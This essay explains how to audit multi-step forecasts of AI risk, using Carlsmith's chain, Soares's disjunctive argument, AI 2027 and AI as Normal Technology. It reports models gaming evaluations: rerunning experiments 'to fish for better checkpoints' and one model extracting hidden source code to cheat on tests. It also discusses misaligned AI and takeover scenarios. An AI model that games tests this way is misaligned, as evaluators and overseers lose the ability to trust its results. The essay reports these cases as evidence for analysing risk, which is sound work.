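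Assuming that the earlier steps have happened doesn't always raise the later probabilities, though. In Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's chain, inventing AGI makes war and regulation more likely, because rival countries would feel threatened and workers would fear for their jobs. That lowers the probability of the later steps that require avoiding war and regulation, so raising every later probability would also be a mistake.

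Kaufman's best evidence for the method comes from business, where companies estimate the share of website visitors who will become customers by multiplying the shares who get past each step. He says this works much better than guessing the final figure. Another commenter recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project multiplied stages all the time. But a company can correct its figures by watching thousands of visitors, and nobody can correct estimates about strategic agents that way because nobody has watched thousands of civilisations build them.

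*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* extends that objection to every numerical estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI. It argues that past events are too different to supply a frequency, and that no theory is good enough to deduce a probability. If that is right, guessing the final probability directly is no more reliable than multiplying six guesses. Carlsmith makes a related point in defence of long chains, which is that a short argument can hide how many things must happen for its conclusion to be true. He tried a version with only three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. As he says, this is a weak check because he was already used to his six numbers.

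### Counting routes instead of steps

Someone who wants an event to look probable can do the reverse and list many ways for it to happen. Many small chances can add up to a large one, as they did for the ten close races in the data-centre example, but the estimates can also contradict each other. In Kaufman's example, a person gives a 50% chance to their country going to war, then 50% to a war with Russia and 50% to a war with China. Unless the two wars can only happen together, the last two estimates imply that the chance of some war is above 50%. Either the first estimate is too low or at least one of the others is too high, and listing the ways doesn't show which.

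Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believes that AI ruin is disjunctive in this way. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He argues that to survive, humanity needs a careful developer to have the time and freedom to use AI well. Researchers must also solve alignment and see every lethal problem early enough to fix it. The organisation that builds the AI must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and must not leak its technology. Failure at any of these points could be enough for ruin.

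This is the same arithmetic Silver applied to Trump, now applied to humanity. Soares had himself warned people about the multiple-stage fallacy, and he anticipates the objection. He agrees that the requirements are correlated, because a civilisation able to meet one is more likely to meet the others. Extra requirements therefore can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. If humanity has a 10% chance of being competent enough to meet them all, it has at least a 10% chance of surviving, however long the list is.

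Soares thinks humanity is unlikely to be that competent, citing the American government's response to COVID-19, which included banning private tests. So his figure of over 90% depends much more on this judgement than on the length of his list. A reader who expects governments to handle AI better than they handled the pandemic can accept every item on the list and still give a much lower number.

The list also leaves out a step. The commenter titotal noticed that Soares never states the premise that an early misaligned AI would succeed in defeating humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had helped to edit the essay, replied that human intelligence is so limited that AI should easily surpass it. In Go, he said, only a year separated AI's first victory over a professional from the last time a professional beat the best AI. But the physical world is harder to master than a board game, and Carlsmith gave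 his similar step only a 40% chance, even after $1 trillion of damage. The claim that at least one thing goes wrong is a disjunction, but adding that it proves fatal creates a conjunction, so the probabilities must be multiplied. If there were a 90% chance that at least one requirement went unmet, and a takeover followed only 40% of the time, the probability of ruin would be 36%.

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) uses a disjunction for a narrower claim, that AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform people. It argues that any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. Here too, it matters whether the advantages could fail separately. Carlsmith notes that some research needs slow laboratory work and physical experiments. If these would hold back both a fast AI and a mathematically brilliant one, listing both advantages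 strengthens the argument less than it appears to.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, discusses an article by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that describes several "survival stories", each a way for humanity to escape destruction by AI. The article treats the stories as layers of protection, all of which must fail for ruin to occur. With four independent layers, each with a 50% chance of failing, the probability of ruin would be about 6%. If survival instead required four independent conditions, each with a 50% chance of being met, the probability of ruin would be about 94%. Someone who knows very little could easily assign 50% to each step in both cases, so their answer would depend on how the argument was laid out. Grossi argues that the relationships between the layers make ruin more probable than multiplying their individual chances of failure suggests, even for someone who has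 no reason to favour either outcome.

### The branches that people forget

Even a writer who looks for alternative routes will probably miss some. Engineers try to avoid this with fault trees, diagrams that sort everything that could go wrong into branches. In *Fault Trees*, first published in 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested how well people notice missing branches.

The experiments used a tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems and vandalism, plus one for "all other problems". People imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and said how many belonged on each branch. Others did the same with a tree that lacked three of the main branches. If those three branches held 40 cars in the full tree, for example, "all other problems" should have gained 40 in the shorter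 one. Both students and garage mechanics added far too few.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations, including that people trust whoever drew the tree and that they are unsure which branch a cause belongs to. They found that the broadest problem was availability, meaning that people don't think of causes that aren't on the page. The Istanbul forecasters may have had the same problem when a question about a diplomatic break didn't mention Poland.

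Carlsmith knew that his chain left out some routes to catastrophe, such as a company building strategic agents out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or putting a dangerous system into use by accident. His 5% is therefore a lower bound for this kind of catastrophe if his other numbers are right, and he suggested adding a percentage point or two. The fault-tree experiments give us reason to suspect that this is too little. Lists of what must go right may also omit routes to a good outcome. Soares mentions one that his list doesn't cover, in which someone copies a human brain into software before anyone builds AGI, and there may be others that nobody has thought of.

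### When splitting a problem helps

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) asked 280 people about ten quantities. Some guessed each total directly, while others estimated several components, which the researchers multiplied. The table shows the typical factor by which people were wrong for seven of the ten quantities. A factor of 1 means a perfect answer.

| Quantity | Direct guess | Built from parts |
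|---|---|---|
| Car accidents in the US per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| US bank failures in a year | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 |

In MacGregor and Armstrong's study, splitting an estimate into parts improved accuracy for five of the six very large numbers, which people find hard to picture, but reduced it for three of the four smaller ones. It did worst on the question about Argentine immigrants, because people were no surer of the parts than of the total and their errors didn't cancel out.

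Errors in the same direction compound. Two components that are each 20% too high make the product 44% too high. If someone underestimates each of Carlsmith's six probabilities by a fifth, the result will be about a quarter of what it should be. None of the quantities in these experiments was the probability of a future event, so they don't show how often this happens in arguments about AI. But they are a reason to check whether anyone knows more about a step than about the conclusion. Engineers have decades of data on the cost of computing, so it makes sense for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders to estimate it separately. It is much less clear that anyone knows more about whether humanity would recover from a $1 trillion AI disaster than about the overall risk.

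### Best guesses and ranges

Giving a single number for each step also leaves out how unsure the forecaster is. In 2022, an entrant in another essay contest, who had a background in health economics, asked 42 people to assign probabilities to a version of Carlsmith's steps. Averaging the answers in ordinary ways gave a risk of catastrophe between about 10% and 50%. The entrant instead used the full spread of answers at each step, and concluded that the best estimate was 1.6% and that the true risk was more likely than not below 3%.

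The numbers from the Trump example help explain why the difference is so large. Suppose there are six steps, each equally likely to have a true probability of 20% or 80%.

| What the forecaster assumes | Average probability that all six happen | Chance that the true probability is below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Every step is exactly 50% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Each step is 20% or 80%, independently of the others | 1.6% | 66% |
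| All six are 20%, or all six are 80% | 13.1% | 50% |

The middle row has 64 equally likely combinations. In 42 of them, at least three steps are at 20%, so the chance that all six happen is about 0.4% or less. A few combinations with almost every step at 80% pull the average up to 1.6%. Multiplying the best guesses therefore gives the correct average, but the risk in a typical case is lower.

For a decision that someone has to make now, the average risk is the right number. If a coin toss has settled whether the risk is 3% or 33%, and nobody has seen the coin, the risk to use is 18%. Knowing that most combinations are fairly safe helps in deciding whether to pay for research that would reveal which combination is real. The contest entrant recommended more of that research, especially on whether people could stop an AI that had already acquired substantial resources.

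In the bottom row, where the steps share a cause, the average is more than eight times as high, for the same reason that Trump's chances were higher than six separate coin tosses would suggest. The steps in AI predictions are likely to share causes too. Someone who has underestimated how hard it is to control AI systems has probably been too optimistic about building safe agents, preventing serious damage and recovering afterwards. Carlsmith also tried drawing values from ranges, and warned that this misses some of the correlations. Disagreement among 42 people also differs from one person's uncertainty, since some of them may know more than others.

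Another option is to express the uncertainty with more than one number. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends a method that uses two figures, belief and plausibility. Belief measures how far the evidence supports a claim, and plausibility measures how far the evidence leaves it open, so a wide gap between them means that much is unknown. Ordinary probabilities can also be given as ranges. If someone can say only that each of six steps has a conditional probability between 50% and 90%, the chance of all six is between 1.6% and 53%. That range includes both Carlsmith's original estimate and the 10% that his later estimate exceeded.

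## How can a reader audit an AI risk story?

A risk narrative is a story or argument that reaches a conclusion about AI risk, alarming or reassuring, through a chain of steps. The procedure proposed below for checking one combines methods from earlier sections with two older practices, one from intelligence analysis and one from safety engineering. Nobody has tested the combination. Most of the news about automated AI research concerns only two of the six steps in *AI 2027*'s account of 2027. Two careful people could agree completely about those two steps and still differ by a factor of 26 on how likely the ending is.

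### The procedure

1. State the conclusion in one sentence, with a date and a way to tell whether it has happened.
2. List the separate claims in the story, including any that it relies on without stating.
3. Mark each claim as needed or as scenery. A claim is needed if the conclusion would no longer follow without it.
4. Set aside needed claims that were already true when the author published. They stay in the argument at 100% and earn no credit.
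5. Give each remaining needed claim a baseline and your own probability, assuming in both cases that the earlier claims have come true. Multiply each set.
6. Add other routes to the same conclusion.
7. Note which steps share a cause, and check that the conditional probabilities reflect it.
8. For each step, name the evidence that would raise or lower its probability.
9. Report the total with the weakest steps beside it, meaning the ones with the lowest probabilities.

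An audit is a new forecast, so its baselines should be what an informed outsider would estimate on the day of the audit. It helps to finish the first four steps before estimating anything, because a reader who dislikes the total can usually find a reason to add or drop a claim.

### Key assumptions checks

Intelligence analysts use a key assumptions check to find the beliefs a conclusion depends on. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) tells them to write down their current conclusion and list every premise behind it, stated or not. They ask why each premise must be true and what could make it false, then keep only the premises the conclusion needs.

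One of the primer's examples is the search for those behind the sniper attacks that killed ten people around Washington in October 2002. A Black man and a 17-year-old boy carried out the attacks together from a blue car, though many people assumed at the time that the killer was a white man acting alone and driving a white van. The assumptions weren't absurd, but treating them as facts narrowed the search.

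The procedure borrows its second, third and eighth steps from this practice. But the check doesn't require numbers, so it can't measure the combined doubt from several reasonable assumptions.

### Assurance cases

Engineers combine such doubts in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a particular use. When the argument is about safety, they call it a safety case. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. The main claim, such as "this platform is safe enough to operate", goes at the top, with the supporting claims below it and the evidence below those. Reviewers look for specific reasons why a claim might be false, or why the claims below it might not be enough to support it.

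Suppose the main claim needs three others, and an engineer's doubts about them are 5%, 10% and 20%. The chance that at least one is false is between 20%, the largest doubt, and 35%, the sum of all three. It is 20% if the other two claims are false only when the most doubtful one is, and about 32% if the claims are independent. The engineer must also allow for having left something out, and a 5% doubt about whether the three claims are enough raises the upper limit to 40%.

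Doubts combine differently when two pieces of evidence support the same claim, because both would have to be misleading for the claim to be false. If two safety tests each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous system and their errors are independent, the chance that both pass it is 1%. That chance could be as high as 10% if the tests share a flaw. Two tests of an AI's honesty could share one if the AI can tell when people are testing it.

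Engineers disagree about whether to reduce all this to one number. Graydon and Holloway (2017) reviewed methods for doing so in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They showed that the methods can give implausible results, and knew of little evidence that any would be trustworthy in practice. That is a good reason to publish the weakest steps along with the total.

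### Auditing *AI 2027*'s account of 2027

In *AI 2027*, the conclusion to audit is that a rapid takeoff in 2027 leads to AI systems taking lasting control away from people. That conclusion doesn't depend on much of the story's detail, such as OpenBrain's valuation or China building a data centre at the Tianwan nuclear plant. The passage about how companies train language models was already true, so it gets no credit as a prediction.

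The race with China is harder to classify. In the story, fear of losing it is a reason to keep using a suspect AI, but competition between American companies could have the same effect. The audit should therefore treat competition as needed and China as one source of it. The story also predicted a much larger lead for the top company than it turned out to have. That error counts against the forecasters, but the smaller lead makes the bad ending slightly more likely, because the company has less time to stop and investigate before its rivals catch up.

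The story also has two endings. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) recounts the "slowdown" ending, in which OpenBrain learns that its best model, Agent-4, is misaligned and shuts it down. Misaligned goals don't guarantee disaster even within the story, so the failure to detect them or act on them needs its own row.

The table shows how an informed outsider and two imaginary auditors might fill in the probabilities. These numbers only illustrate the method, and nobody has defended them as estimates. The deadline for the first three claims is the end of 2027, and each probability assumes that the claims above it have come true.

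| Needed claim | Baseline | Unworried auditor | Worried auditor | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coding: a leading company would rather lose its programmers than its coding AI | 70% | 60% | 90% | Whether companies still hire programmers, and for what |
| Automated AI research: it would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | 45% | 35% | 75% | Whether AI makes discoveries as good as those in new human papers |
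| Rapid arrival of superintelligence: AI soon outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% | 25% | 70% | Whether progress speeds up or meets bottlenecks as AI takes over research |
| Misaligned goals: this AI wants things that conflict with human control | 40% | 30% | 80% | Tests of what models do when they think nobody is watching |
| Failure to detect or act: people miss this or don't stop it in time | 50% | 40% | 70% | Whether companies pause after warning signs |
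| Loss of control: the AI gains lasting power over people | 50% | 40% | 80% | Exercises in which defenders try to contain a capable AI |
| **All six** | **1.1%** | **0.25%** | **21%** | |

Readers can compare some of the early numbers with real forecasts. FutureSearch gave a roughly 31% chance that a lab would report crossing a threshold for automated or accelerated AI research before the end of 2027. The first two baselines also multiply to about 31%, although crossing a company's threshold isn't the same as replacing its researchers. Lifland and colleagues think automated researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. The worried auditor gives this a 68% chance. That auditor's first three numbers multiply to 47%, within the 35% to 65% range that Lifland and colleagues gave for AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The last three rows have no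 comparable forecasts.

The rapid arrival of superintelligence has the lowest probability in the baseline and unworried columns, and in the worried column it ties for lowest with the failure to detect or act. All three people should therefore report that probability beside their totals. If they report only the 0.25% or the 21%, readers may assume that the dispute is mainly about whether AI could be dangerous.

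The unworried auditor's total also depends heavily on the date. If the deadline for the first three steps moved to the end of 2035, this auditor might raise them to 90%, 70% and 50%. The total would then be 1.5%, six times as high, even if the auditor's view of whether superintelligence would be dangerous stayed the same. People could also lose control in other ways, for example if several companies built dangerous systems at once, or if an AI took control without being better than people at everything. The 0.25% is therefore an estimate for this story only, and is too low as an estimate of the overall risk of losing control to AI.

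The last three steps probably share a cause, as Carlsmith's do, because an AI that nobody understands is harder to align, test and contain. Speed also connects the steps, because a company that goes from automated research to superintelligence in a few months has little time for testing. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's concern that, if AI systems improve themselves, rare cases of misalignment could grow "more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them."

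### What do we know about automated AI research?

*AI 2027*'s second step has the most new evidence, some of which seems contradictory. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether AI can make a discovery from start to finish. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a better way of training a language model. For comparison, it used a method that humans had recently invented and neither AI had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

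Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain by a generous estimate, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Both models also reran almost identical experiments so that a lucky result would make their methods look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models also failed to match the human method, even though they had probably seen it during training.

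This is good evidence that those models couldn't replace human researchers, though it comes from a single research problem. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar result in two case studies. Agents worked for six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models in November to design new tests of AI, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful.

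In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Claude has also become better at choosing what to do next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers at difficult points in real projects. Claude's judgement matched the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

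An AI can lead a quarter of a company's research work and still fail at Epoch AI's task, because much of that work is more routine than inventing a new method. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated, from 0 to 5, how far AI automates each one. A list like that would be a better basis for this step than a single percentage, since a few tasks that AI can't do might delay all the others.

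The 26% alone also can't explain the acceleration at Anthropic. Suppose the share measures working time. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and helped with nothing else, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74% would still take as long. Lifland and colleagues derived a factor of 1.7 from METR's report. If both figures are right, AI must also be speeding up human-led work.

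METR's report contains further reasons for caution. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that the estimated rate of improvement on Anthropic's benchmark index was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life". Readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

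AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code in October, but the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, October 2026, "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..."). By late November, the lab's chief was saying that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, November 2026, "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases"). The situation may have changed in those weeks, or he may have been using a looser standard than the October report.

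This evidence should raise the probability of automated coding more than the probability of automated research. Public models clearly cannot yet replace the best researchers, but the deadline is more than a year away and the trend is steep. If Claude's share grew by another 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach about 76% in August 2027 and 100% in early 2028. If the odds kept multiplying by the same factor as between February and August, it would pass 90% by February 2027. Neither calculation allows for the last few tasks being the hardest, as METR's and Epoch AI's results suggest they will be.

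### Auditing "AI as Normal Technology"

Reassuring arguments have steps too. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the world over decades, much as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give people time to find and fix problems. They also think that ordinary methods such as monitoring, fail-safes and limited access can keep AI under control, and that companies won't give it important powers before it has proved reliable in less important jobs.

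The conclusion to audit is that people remain in control of AI through 2035 because AI spreads slowly and ordinary safeguards work. The same two auditors supply the probabilities, which are again illustrative.

| Needed claim | Baseline | Unworried auditor | Worried auditor | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow diffusion: people still do most of today's white-collar work at the end of 2035 | 60% | 80% | 25% | The share of working hours that AI replaces |
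| Time to adapt: institutions find and respond to new dangers before they become catastrophic | 70% | 80% | 50% | The delay between a new danger and a working response |
| Ordinary safeguards suffice | 85% | 95% | 70% | Whether AI gets past monitoring and access limits |
| **All three** | **36%** | **61%** | **9%** | |

The evidence on the first claim is mixed. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met its standard for an employee. The rapid growth of AI companies' revenue counts against the claim, though revenue can grow a lot before AI does most white-collar work.

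The second claim looks weaker. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that governance, education and evaluation methods were struggling to keep pace with AI. The claim also assumes that the worst dangers arrive only as AI spreads, which a key assumptions check should expose. An AI company can use its own model for research as soon as training ends. In *AI 2027*, the danger develops inside one company while most of the economy has barely changed, so slow diffusion elsewhere wouldn't prevent it.

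Evidence about the third claim is mixed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Such a threshold works as a safeguard only if people can agree on when it has been crossed.

The unworried auditor gives this story only a 61% probability but may still be about 98% sure that people will remain in control until 2035. People could also stay in control if AI spread quickly but did what they wanted, or if governments restricted it before it became dangerous. The 61% matters because Narayanan and Kapoor also use their account to argue against drastic restrictions. Someone who expects people to stay in control only because governments will impose such restrictions accepts their conclusion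 but not their policy advice.

A reader can doubt one story without believing the other. The worried auditor gives 21% to *AI 2027*'s ending and 9% to the normal-technology account, which leaves 70% for futures that fit neither. In an article that AI Futures Project lists as "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology", writers from both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it became roughly as capable as people at everything. They also agreed that if AI that strong arrived soon, it wouldn't be normal. Much of their disagreement is therefore about the first three rows of the *AI 2027* table.

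### Where two fair auditors would differ

In the *AI 2027* table, the worried auditor's total is 84 times the unworried auditor's. The first three steps account for a factor of 9 in that difference, and the last three for a factor of about 9.3. If both auditors became certain that companies would automate coding and AI research by the end of 2027, the worried auditor's total would rise to 31% and the unworried auditor's to 1.2%, which is still a 26-fold difference.

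Well-informed people drew different conclusions from the autumn's evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz thought METR's report mostly confirmed what was already apparent. He noted that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once but hadn't otherwise sped up. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. By contrast, *DeepMind argues against the singularity* summarises a paper in which fourteen Google DeepMind researchers expect superintelligence to come through a series of breakthroughs instead of one sudden leap, although they don't rule out runaway acceleration.

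Auditors can also disagree about what a piece of evidence shows. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The worried auditor might see an AI getting around the rules to pursue a goal its developers didn't intend, while the unworried auditor might see a training fault that developers noticed and can correct. Cheating on a test is very different from wanting power over people, so it should change an auditor's estimate for the fourth step only modestly. It matters more for the fifth step, because tests are one of the main ways to detect bad goals, and METR found that its measurement depended heavily on how it treated the cheating.

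After a good audit, the two auditors should know what evidence to watch for. They could agree now to revise their assessments of the fourth step if models still cheat at a similar rate after developers have spent a year trying to stop it. They may never agree about the sixth step, because direct evidence about it might come too late for anyone to use.

### How to game an audit

An auditor can get almost any result by choosing which conclusion to test. A critic of *AI 2027* can insist on the exact year, while a defender can extend the deadline until the early steps are nearly certain. Either can also dismiss an inconvenient claim as incidental detail. If a critic treats China's nationalisation of AI research as necessary to the story, the whole story seems refuted if the nationalisation doesn't happen.

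Wording near a threshold also leaves room for interpretation. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2, and the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A reader of the public version might have assumed a figure like 1.3. An audit should therefore record the estimate and its range as well as the verdict.

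Choosing which evidence to cite can sway an estimate just as effectively. METR's report lets a writer support a high estimate for automated research by citing 1.9 or a low one by citing 1.4. Forecasts that seem independent may also rest on the same source. Lifland and colleagues named METR's report as the biggest reason for their new dates, so treating their forecast and the report as separate evidence would double-count much of it.

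An audit can fail if the auditor starts by assuming the answer, as happened in a case from safety engineering. In 2006, a fire destroyed a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people preparing its safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was already safe. They treated the work as paperwork and missed the dangers it was meant to find.

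Some precautions take little effort. An auditor can publish the list of claims before the probabilities and ask both the story's author and a critic to correct it. The auditor can also apply the same rules to an opposing story, as in the two tables here. If an auditor requires an exact date from *AI 2027* but accepts "over decades" from Narayanan and Kapoor, the comparison is unfair regardless of the totals.

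### Do audits improve judgement?

Nobody has tested this procedure, and the evidence on similar ones is not very encouraging. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) studied the analysis of competing hypotheses, a structured method in which analysts list several explanations and compare each piece of evidence with all of them. Analysts who had just learned the method were slightly less accurate on a probability task than colleagues who used no particular method.

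The researchers got much better results with two simpler steps. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged the results across analysts, which together cut the average error by 61%. The task had known answers and was much simpler than forecasting AI, but the result suggests that checking for consistency and combining several people's estimates may improve an audit more than filling in a table. Several people should therefore do the audit separately before comparing numbers.

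A direct test of auditing would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could collect AI forecasts whose steps will resolve within a year, randomly assign readers to audit them or read them normally for the same amount of time, and compare the two groups' log scores on each step. They could also add a few obvious predictions to half of the forecasts to see whether auditing stops readers from giving the bold ones unearned credit.
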